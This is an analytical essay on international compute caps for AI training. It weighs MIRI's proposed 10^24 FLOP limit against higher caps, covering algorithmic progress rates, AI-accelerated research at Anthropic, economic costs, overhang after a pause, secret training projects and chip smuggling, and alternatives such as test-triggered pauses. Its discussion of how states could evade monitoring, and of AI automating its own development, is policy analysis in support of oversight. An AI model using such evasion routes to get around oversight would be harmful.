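An alternative is minimax regret, which some writers prefer because it takes forgone benefits into account. It favours the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice available. With the invented units, choosing MIRI's cap of 10^24 over one at Grok 4's level carries a regret of at most 2.7 units. Choosing the higher cap carries a regret of almost the whole loss L if the dangerous level turns out to lie between the two. So minimax regret favours MIRI's cap for any large L, but only if the dangerous level could realistically lie in that range. With algorithms held fixed, the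 existing models are strong evidence that it doesn't.

The most common objection to strong precautionary principles is that they paralyse. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* puts it that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", since every course carries some risk. Low caps carry risks too. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports giving humanity the ability to halt AI development, but warns that an international halt could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, or let progress build up and then arrive faster than society can adapt. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.)

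The economist Alan Randall answers that most precautionary principles apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. If superintelligence could kill everyone, that seems right about the choice between some cap and none, but it is much less clear for the choice between a cap at 10^24 and one at the frontier. Both caps would stop anyone from training a larger model than those that exist, but the lower one would require governments to search for much smaller clusters, with more intrusive inspections and more chances for a dispute between the United States and China.

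Irreversibility, the argument's second premise, can also favour looser rules. Sims explains in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that irreversible environmental damage justifies stricter policy, while sunk costs and political inflexibility justify laxer policy. Economists have often found the second effect to be larger, he notes. Extinction, unlike a treaty, is permanent, so the comparison is limited. But if governments would find it hard to raise a cap after building an agency and an inspection system around it, they should be more careful not to set it too low.

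The philosopher Martin Peterson has a more abstract objection, a proof that precautionary principles conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem disputes three of its premises. Randall adds that the proof assumes people can list all the outcomes and compare their likelihoods, which isn't possible in the cases that call for precaution.

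Tiny chances of enormous losses pose a harder problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption an ideal planner would give up to remove various extinction risks from AI. In one case with small risks, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent every year. Even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible, the planner would sacrifice a substantial share if AI were expected to bring fast growth and the planner cared enough about the future. If those values of L are right, almost any chance of extinction could outweigh the benefits of training larger models. But the same multiplication would justify nearly any precaution against nearly any scenario in which everyone dies, including scenarios in which halting AI causes the disaster.

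The usual remedy is to consider a threat's size only if the threat is plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik proposes judging plausibility on scientific grounds such as precedent, coherence with existing knowledge, and explanatory power. Superintelligence from a training run far larger than any so far has some support of this kind, because larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Precedent is firmly against superintelligence from 10^24 FLOP with the methods of 2025, though it would be more plausible with the more efficient methods of 2030.

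## How much lower must the cap be to allow for better algorithms?

If algorithms stayed fixed, the record of existing models would support a cap near the frontier, not far below it. Algorithmic progress is a separate and better reason for a low cap, because a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that is harmless with the methods of 2025 could be dangerous with those of 2030.

### Effective compute

Researchers express improvements in algorithms as equivalent increases in compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the progress between two models as a scale-up factor. This factor is how many times as much compute developers would have needed to match the better model without new algorithms. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by this factor.

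Suppose efficiency improves r-fold each year. A run at the cap C, made t years after the cap takes effect, then matches a run of

C × r^t

with the methods of the starting date. Let F0 be the largest run that people know to be safe with those starting methods. New models stay within that level for T years only if

C ≤ F0 / r^T.

If F0 is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap meant to last two years could be 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and one meant to last five years could be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. For the twenty years that ControlAI wants, the cap would have to be 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in six minutes.

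If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP matches DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) after 1.3 years and Grok 4 after 5.7 years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it takes seven months and 2.7 years, respectively. Cutting the cap tenfold delays each match by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

### How fast do methods improve?

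MIRI's figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. To make this estimate, they assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls that assumption clearly false and reports a critic's calculation that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

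Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single recipe in several sizes, to see what compute alone contributes. Capability rose by 0.168 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit of the natural logarithm). The most capable models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. Getting that gain from compute alone would take a factor of

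e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The range is very wide, from 1 to 50, because the three families give quite different slopes.

When MIRI explained its thresholds, it mentioned a forthcoming analysis of newer data that showed a much faster trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, followed in December 2025. For each capability level, Scher measured how quickly the least training compute needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with a tenth of the compute.

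Scher's results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which a commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that threefold is too low. Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. He predicted that by late September 2026 somebody would use only about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what MIRI's cap allows, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^24.

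Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The table shows how long MIRI's cap would hold at various rates.

| Improvement per year | Estimate from | 10^24 FLOP matches DeepSeek-R1 after | 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 after |
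|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and others (2024) | 1.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 9 months | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | Scher, overall view | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 4 months | 1.5 years |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon others can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging when models permitted under a cap will match Grok 4. But if Grok 4 is safe, so is a model that only matches it, and the danger begins only when permitted models go well beyond anything that exists. At that stage they would have no stronger model to learn from, so the slower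 frontier rate is a better guide. A regulator who set the cap by the 60-fold figure would therefore make it too low.

### Do the gains reach small runs?

All these calculations assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time. Together, the improvements tested gave less than a tenfold saving. Including others from the literature, the total explained was still less than a hundredfold, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

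Much of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the experiments, its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the runs of 2023 and estimate a total compute saving of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of that saving on a logarithmic scale.

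A developer training at MIRI's cap would already get nearly all the benefit of those methods, because the cap is about 77 times higher than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP used for the "large" runs in that calculation. The developer would miss only inventions that need 10^26 FLOP or more to be useful. The smaller gains for small runs therefore add little to the case for a higher cap.

A cap could also slow the search for new methods, because those that work best at large scale may look unimpressive in small trials. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

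The evidence for such a slowdown is thin, though. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and covered methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Ho also thinks most of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. He points out that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that a cap alone would not stop progress.

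### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of these estimates rely on models released by early 2026 at the latest, and at least one leading company has made faster progress since then. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

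That baseline was itself fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling, across the whole industry, to April 2024.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. That leaves better methods and data as the explanation, which has a surprisingly large effect on r. Suppose Anthropic's training compute used to grow fivefold a year, like the industry's, and its efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew fifteenfold. If each multiplication of effective compute by a given factor adds the same amount of capability, doubling the pace means growth of 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. With compute still growing fivefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 45.

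That figure depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, which would make r about 9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment. And a company with far fewer chips for experiments probably couldn't improve its methods as quickly. Even so, a cap designed around threefold progress now looks unlikely to last as long as planned. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

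### What a count of pre-training leaves out

Some of the apparent efficiency gain is uncounted compute. Scher's figures mostly cover pre-training. He thinks post-training adds less than 10 per cent to the compute for most of the models, but it added a lot for Grok 4. If developers move compute from pre-training to post-training, the shift will look like an improvement in methods in a database that covers only pre-training. The MIRI draft also limits post-training, so it would block this part of the gain.

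A training cap would not block longer reasoning at run time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. Within a few months, models did more computing per answer and wrote out their reasoning, and developers used more reinforcement learning. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes.

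Scher doesn't think the cost of inference offers much protection, because a single dangerous task is usually cheap. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, is more hopeful about dangerous abilities that need a great deal of inference, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

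A developer can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. At that ratio, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25. No one has shown that the ratio holds for today's models, but the possibility matters because the MIRI draft leaves every existing model in use as a potential teacher. Aguirre's cap accounts for distillation by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

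### The cap and the research ban

How low the cap must be depends on how well the MIRI draft's ban on research into better algorithms works. If the ban stopped all algorithmic progress, r would be 1, and the cap could stay at F0 forever, apart from a margin for cheating and bad accounting.

The formula also gives the fastest algorithmic progress a cap can withstand, (F0 / C)^(1/T) per year. The limits below use Grok 4's training run as F0.

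| Cap (FLOP) | Fastest tolerable progress, 5 years | Fastest tolerable progress, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.5-fold a year | 1.36-fold a year |
| 10^25 | 2.2-fold a year | 1.22-fold a year |
| 10^26 | 1.4-fold a year | 1.08-fold a year |

A low cap makes a difference to a five-year halt. MIRI's cap is just low enough to last that long if unrestricted research improves algorithms threefold a year, but not if it improves them sixfold. None of the three caps would last twenty years unless governments stopped most research. Over that period, cutting the cap a hundredfold raises the rate of progress it can tolerate from 8 to 36 per cent a year. Holding progress even to 36 per cent would be a remarkable success for a research ban by present standards, and holding it to 8 per cent would be only somewhat more remarkable. A twenty-year halt therefore depends almost entirely on the ban, and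 the lower cap helps only a little.

The low cap is more useful as insurance in case the ban fails. If methods then improved tenfold a year, runs at 10^24 would match Grok 4 after 2.7 years, while runs at 10^26 would match it after only about eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. One such invention would use up the whole margin below Grok 4 at 10^26, while a cap of 10^24 would leave room for three. This is the best reason for a cap well below the frontier, but it applies only if the ban is unreliable.

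Governments could instead start with a high cap and lower it as methods improve. This works only until the cap falls below the smallest secret run that inspectors can reliably find. If that limit is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a cap that starts at Grok 4's level would reach it in under five years with threefold annual progress, and in about two with tenfold. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

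It is uncertain whether a ban could work. In its favour, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them regularly. Barnett adds that a country would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too.

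### When AI does the research

Interviews with researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research. Scher and colleagues concede that limits on training are not enough once a model can automate much of AI development, because it could find algorithms that make up for the missing hardware. Governments would then need the controls on inference that the draft is designed to avoid. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett notes that no country can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

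The models of late 2026 may be close to this point. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

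These models probably don't fully automate AI research, since doubling the speed of a large human research team falls far short of replacing it. But "substantially" is a weaker standard, and a model that doubles the pace of progress arguably meets it. If so, an agreement signed now couldn't use the newest models as its safe level F0. It would have to limit their use in AI research, whether the training cap was 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP.

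## What would a cap near or below the frontier cost?

Most people who use AI would notice no change on the day a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect, because their existing chatbots and agents would still work. The losses would grow over the following years, as people went without the better models that companies had planned.

### What would stop and what would continue

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules of any plan with a cap at this level. The table shows how they would apply to some common activities.

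| Activity | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using an existing model, whatever its size | Continues, in monitored facilities if the cluster exceeds sixteen H100s |
| Writing better prompts for an existing model | Continues |
| Retraining an existing model with up to 10^22 FLOP | Continues |
| Retraining it with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval |
| Retraining it with more than 10^23 FLOP | Stops |
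| Training a new general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP | Stops |
| Training a self-driving system above 10^24 FLOP | Stops unless officials grant an exception |
| Manufacturing AI chips | Continues under monitoring |
| Designing faster AI chips | Restricted, and probably banned |

Article IV makes no exception for training runs already under way. A company with a half-trained model above the cap would have to stop training it, so companies that saw the agreement coming would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

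Developers could still keep an existing model's knowledge up to date. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, one approved run of 10^23 FLOP could train Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) on another

10^23 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10 tokens,

or roughly the text of 300,000 books. That is plenty for a year's news and research papers. It is much too little for the heavy reinforcement learning that developers have recently used to make models better at reasoning.

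Existing models could also become more useful without retraining, because the draft's limits on training methods don't cover techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues think somebody might discover a way to prompt an old model that makes it perform much better on some critical test, and they want inspectors to watch for this.

### How the starting date changes the loss

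If the cap had begun in November 2025, the public would have kept access to the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP that existed by mid-2025 and a few later ones, with Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the best. If it began in December 2026, the public would also keep access to Mythos 5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Effective compute roughly measures the difference. If it kept to the older trend of about fifteenfold growth a year, it grew about 19-fold (15^(13/12)) over those thirteen months. Progress at Anthropic, at least, has probably been faster.

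Waiting therefore reduces one drawback of the cap, since people get to keep better models, but it makes others worse. Companies have invested far more in chips since 2025, and the newer models are more likely to need limits on how people use them, which would offset some of the benefit of waiting.

### Benefits forgone

A cap that worked would delay superintelligence and whatever good it might do. Any successful plan to prevent superintelligence has this drawback, including an effective cap at 10^27 FLOP. Because it is lower, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would also prevent new models that are better than today's but far from superintelligent.

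*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives figures that help separate what existing models could still deliver from what would require new ones. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI "workers" of that ability grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. The paper argues that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in under a decade.

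Most of the tenfold annual fall in running costs comes from better training, so a cap with a research ban would largely end it. Hardware could keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, which over five years would let people run existing models about a hundred times as much as on the cap's first day (2.5^5 ≈ 98). Without the cap, both trends together would allow about ten million times as much. These trends may well slow, but the cap would probably still leave room for a large increase in the use of AI while preventing a much larger one.

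If a model can't do a task, running more copies of it can't replace a better model. The leading models of late 2026 still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so AI would probably need new models to do research with little supervision. Existing models can already do a great deal with supervision. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI has raised the company's pace of progress by about 70 per cent, though only on well-specified tasks and at a company with enormous computing power. Under a cap, researchers in other sciences would not have to give up that kind of help.

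A cap would slow some fields more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. A freeze would slow mathematics the most, because a better model can produce better results there almost at once. Existing models could keep working through problems within their reach, but harder ones would take longer to solve.

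Drug development depends on slow experiments, and a better model can only partly shorten them. The draft also encourages specialised AI for diagnosis and drug discovery. Medical progress would therefore depend less on new general-purpose models, but each year's delay to an effective treatment means more deaths.

Carlsmith discusses an attempt by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to count the lives lost by delaying superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, and safe superintelligence might greatly extend people's lives. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run delay should generally last no more than a few years. This holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99 per cent, because the best length of delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it.

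Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and accepts a longer delay. He puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75 per cent and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve each year for some years but perhaps not for decades, which counts against a fixed term as long as ControlAI's twenty years.

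A low cap could slow the safety research that determines how fast the risk falls. The draft's limit on post-training would restrict experiments on existing models unless officials made an exception. Carlsmith wants any restraint to leave room for safety research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, because human experts are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for safety research "an irresponsible gamble", since a model good enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to trust. The cap could make the halt last much longer than necessary if Carlsmith is right, but it would prevent little useful safety research if Scher and colleagues are.

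### Money already committed

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan assumes that a leading AI company uses 50 per cent of its computing power to develop stronger models, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent to do safety research. If Anthropic's agreements followed that split, up to about $260 billion would go to developing stronger models, which the cap would mostly forbid.

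Investors wouldn't lose all of that, because the same chips can run existing models. If every company moved its development chips to serving customers, the computing power available to customers would roughly double, from 45 to 95 per cent of the total. Prices would probably fall, so part of the investors' loss would be a gain for users.

Some equipment would lose more of its value. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow connections. The costly networks that join thousands of chips would then be of little use. Owners would also have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't reliably monitor. Refitting chips with secure controls might take one to two years, and AI chips typically last only a few years, so a long shutdown could destroy much of their value.

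The ban on designing better chips would protect the owners of existing chips, because their hardware would become obsolete more slowly. Chip designers would bear the cost of the ban instead.

Spending on new training would almost disappear. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will each cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. MIRI estimates that a run at its proposed cap would cost around a million dollars.

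The draft acknowledges that the cap would hurt industry and financial markets. It suggests that governments could buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites, but it doesn't estimate the cost. Companies and investors would have strong financial reasons to fight the cap. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

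### Sudden progress when the cap ends

A cap could also make AI more dangerous later. If chips and ideas accumulate while the cap is in place, developers could use them all at once when it ends, leaving society little time to adapt. This accumulation is known as an overhang.

Gan models a pause during which computing power keeps doubling every six months, and he assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. After five years, companies would have about a thousand times as much computing power and could do research 32 times as fast. Without a pause, AI in the model takes eighteen months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the pause came at the start of that period and developers then went ahead at full speed, Gan's equations imply that the same advance would take about one month. His numbers are illustrative,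 but progress would be faster after a pause under any assumptions in which chips keep accumulating.

The MIRI draft has a partial answer. Its Executive Council could limit chip production to replacements for old chips and a modest expansion, and the research ban would slow the build-up of ideas. The Council could also raise the cap in steps. Carlsmith similarly would rather reapply safety standards at each new level of capability than have one long pause followed by a race.

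These measures would help if governments lifted the cap on purpose, but much less if the agreement collapsed. A country that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A country that had decided to race would hardly give up those clusters willingly, and the draft acknowledges that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building weapons.

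The size of the jump after a freeze depends more on how long the freeze lasts than on how low the cap is. Whether the cap on new models is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, the best models in use at first would be the ones that already existed, so society would later face roughly the same jump.

### Secret projects

If honest developers stop, a dishonest one can overtake them, and Gan calculates how much warning the others would get. In his example, a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. After a two-year pause, with chips still accumulating, a secret programme would need less than six months. At 18.9 months into the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it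 makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

A limit on chip production would slow Gan's clock, but it would also slow the hardware growth that accounts for much of the remaining benefit from existing models. To make a pause safer this way, governments would have to give up some of the wider use of today's AI.

The low cap makes cheating less rewarding, at least at first. A secret run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would produce a worse model than the ones people can legally use. A cheater using the methods of late 2026 would need about 10^27 FLOP to get ahead, and 10,000 hidden H100s would take around three years to do that much training. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster that size.

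Better algorithms would shorten that time. Using the older estimates of algorithmic progress, Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in just over two years, and a project with a hundredth in about four and a half. He points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years under a treaty with no effective means of verification. Finding every chip would also be hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

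Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing disaster for at least a few years, because AI development needs so much hardware. He is much less confident about a pause lasting decades.

### Government power over chips and researchers

Under the draft, governments would update a register of large chip clusters every 90 days, and data centres would have to accept inspectors, cameras and perhaps remote off-switches. Officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and punish them for forbidden research. The draft also raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The United States and China would decide which mid-sized models everyone else in the coalition could train.

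Carlsmith finds controls on chips somewhat frightening, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much more frightening. He worries most about arrangements that put AI development itself under a single authority. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

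The draft replies that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and it proposes narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries to prevent abuse.

That comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which the same authors think developers are not on track to achieve. If nobody could control it, the danger would be extinction rather than dictatorship, and the case for the cap would have to rest on that danger. The reply still has some force, though, because AI well short of superintelligence could also help a small group seize power.

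### The American lead

American companies are ahead, and a halt would give up part of that advantage. Scher and colleagues put the lead over the nearest Chinese company at about six months and admit that their agreement would cede it. A freeze could in principle keep every country in its present position, but Carlsmith explains that international safety checks could expose trade secrets, and that an authoritarian government that caught up might use AI to gain lasting power. He thinks advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this.

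A low cap would weaken the American lead in AI more than a high one would. Much of that lead comes from having more chips, but anyone with a thousand H100s could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. The largest data centres would no longer be an advantage in training new models, though the United States would still have its existing models and more computing power to run them.

Carlsmith answers the fear of losing the race with an example. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your country has reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may be far more than winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest when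 the expected harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy.

Both arguments require leaders to believe the risk is high. Carlsmith notes that a government that didn't believe this might rush ahead regardless of what its rival did. For such a government, giving up the lead would only be a loss, so it would have little reason to sign.

### Benefits beyond the narrow aim

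Some people would count the absence of stronger models as a benefit. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between major powers, so people who don't fear losing control of AI might still support it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why institutions might need the time. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper doesn't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but it predicts that human decision-making would struggle to keep up.

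The cap would do less about harms from existing models. Employers could keep replacing workers with them, and criminals could keep using those with public weights. Defenders, like attackers, would have to manage without stronger models. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them, so it is better that neither side gets stronger tools.

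The cap could either increase or reduce concentration of power. It would stop any company from pulling far ahead with a new model, but it would also protect the companies that already own the best ones, since nobody could legally train a large rival. Public models would provide some competition if they were good enough when the cap began.

These side benefits could help build a coalition large enough to pass the cap, but they could also make the cap harder to lift. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may want progress on unemployment, misuse and concentration of power before they allow larger training runs again. Someone who supported the cap to protect jobs would have no reason to give it up just because researchers had shown that larger models were safe.

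## Could a narrower rule prevent superintelligence as well?

Most alternatives to a low cap would let companies keep training large models until some sign of danger appeared. If large models are harmless, such a rule sacrifices far less than the MIRI draft. But its supporters have to answer MIRI's objection that people learn what a model can do only after training it.

A good alternative would also limit the losses from false alarms, where a rule stops a model that would have done no harm. A cap of 10^24 FLOP does this badly because it blocks every harmless model that needs more training compute.

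### Stopping when tests show danger

In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues ended their review of treaty proposals by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the treaty's compute threshold. Developers could train above it, but the institutes would test each such model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

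Testing during training partly answers MIRI's objection. If inspectors test a model each time its training compute doubles, a dangerous ability would have to appear and do its damage between two tests. Testing is a weaker answer for post-training, because a short final stage can add abilities that the model didn't have during the earlier tests.

The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science because rewording a prompt can significantly change a result, and they cite the British institute's view that tests can't certify a model as safe. Their treaty is unclear about what happens when results are inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments are required to order a pause only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. A model close to superintelligence would probably fall between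 those two standards.

False alarms would be fairly common. Luca Righetti, a researcher the review cites, points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe, but passing the test doesn't prove that it's dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, but nobody could run a trial like that for superintelligence.

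Each false alarm would be cheap, though, because the developer could save the partly trained model and resume training later. Renting 100,000 H100s for a month costs about $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the developer could earn some of that back by using the chips to serve customers.

### PauseAI's limit at GPT-4

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. GPT-4 itself took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would exceed the compute limit. The rule exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

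This looks ten times looser than MIRI's cap, but the capability test has made it stricter. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If training efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer in December 2026 could match it with

(2.1 × 10^25) / 3^3.75 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

a third of what MIRI would allow. At tenfold a year, the figure is about 4 × 10^21, which is below even MIRI's Monitored Threshold. PauseAI also suggests that an international agency should approve training runs for models above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. Training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes only about 10^20 FLOP.

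PauseAI largely shares MIRI's objection and warns against relying fully on evaluations. Its capability test applies before training, so someone would have to predict what a model will be able to do. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI accepts this is hard. Nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, and PauseAI says that may never change. In practice, its rule would ban nearly all new general-purpose models, at least for now, so it isn't a narrower alternative.

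### A cap that rises in steps

Governments could also set the cap at the size of the largest existing training run and raise it gradually. Companies could then keep training models as large as today's. Enforcement would be easier too, because a hidden cluster would take longer to exceed a higher cap. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about nineteen months to exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

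A rising cap slows progress without stopping it. If the cap doubles every two years, roughly the historical pace of improvement in chips, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, or 1,400-fold in five years. At the older trend of fifteenfold a year, the same growth would take 2.7 years.

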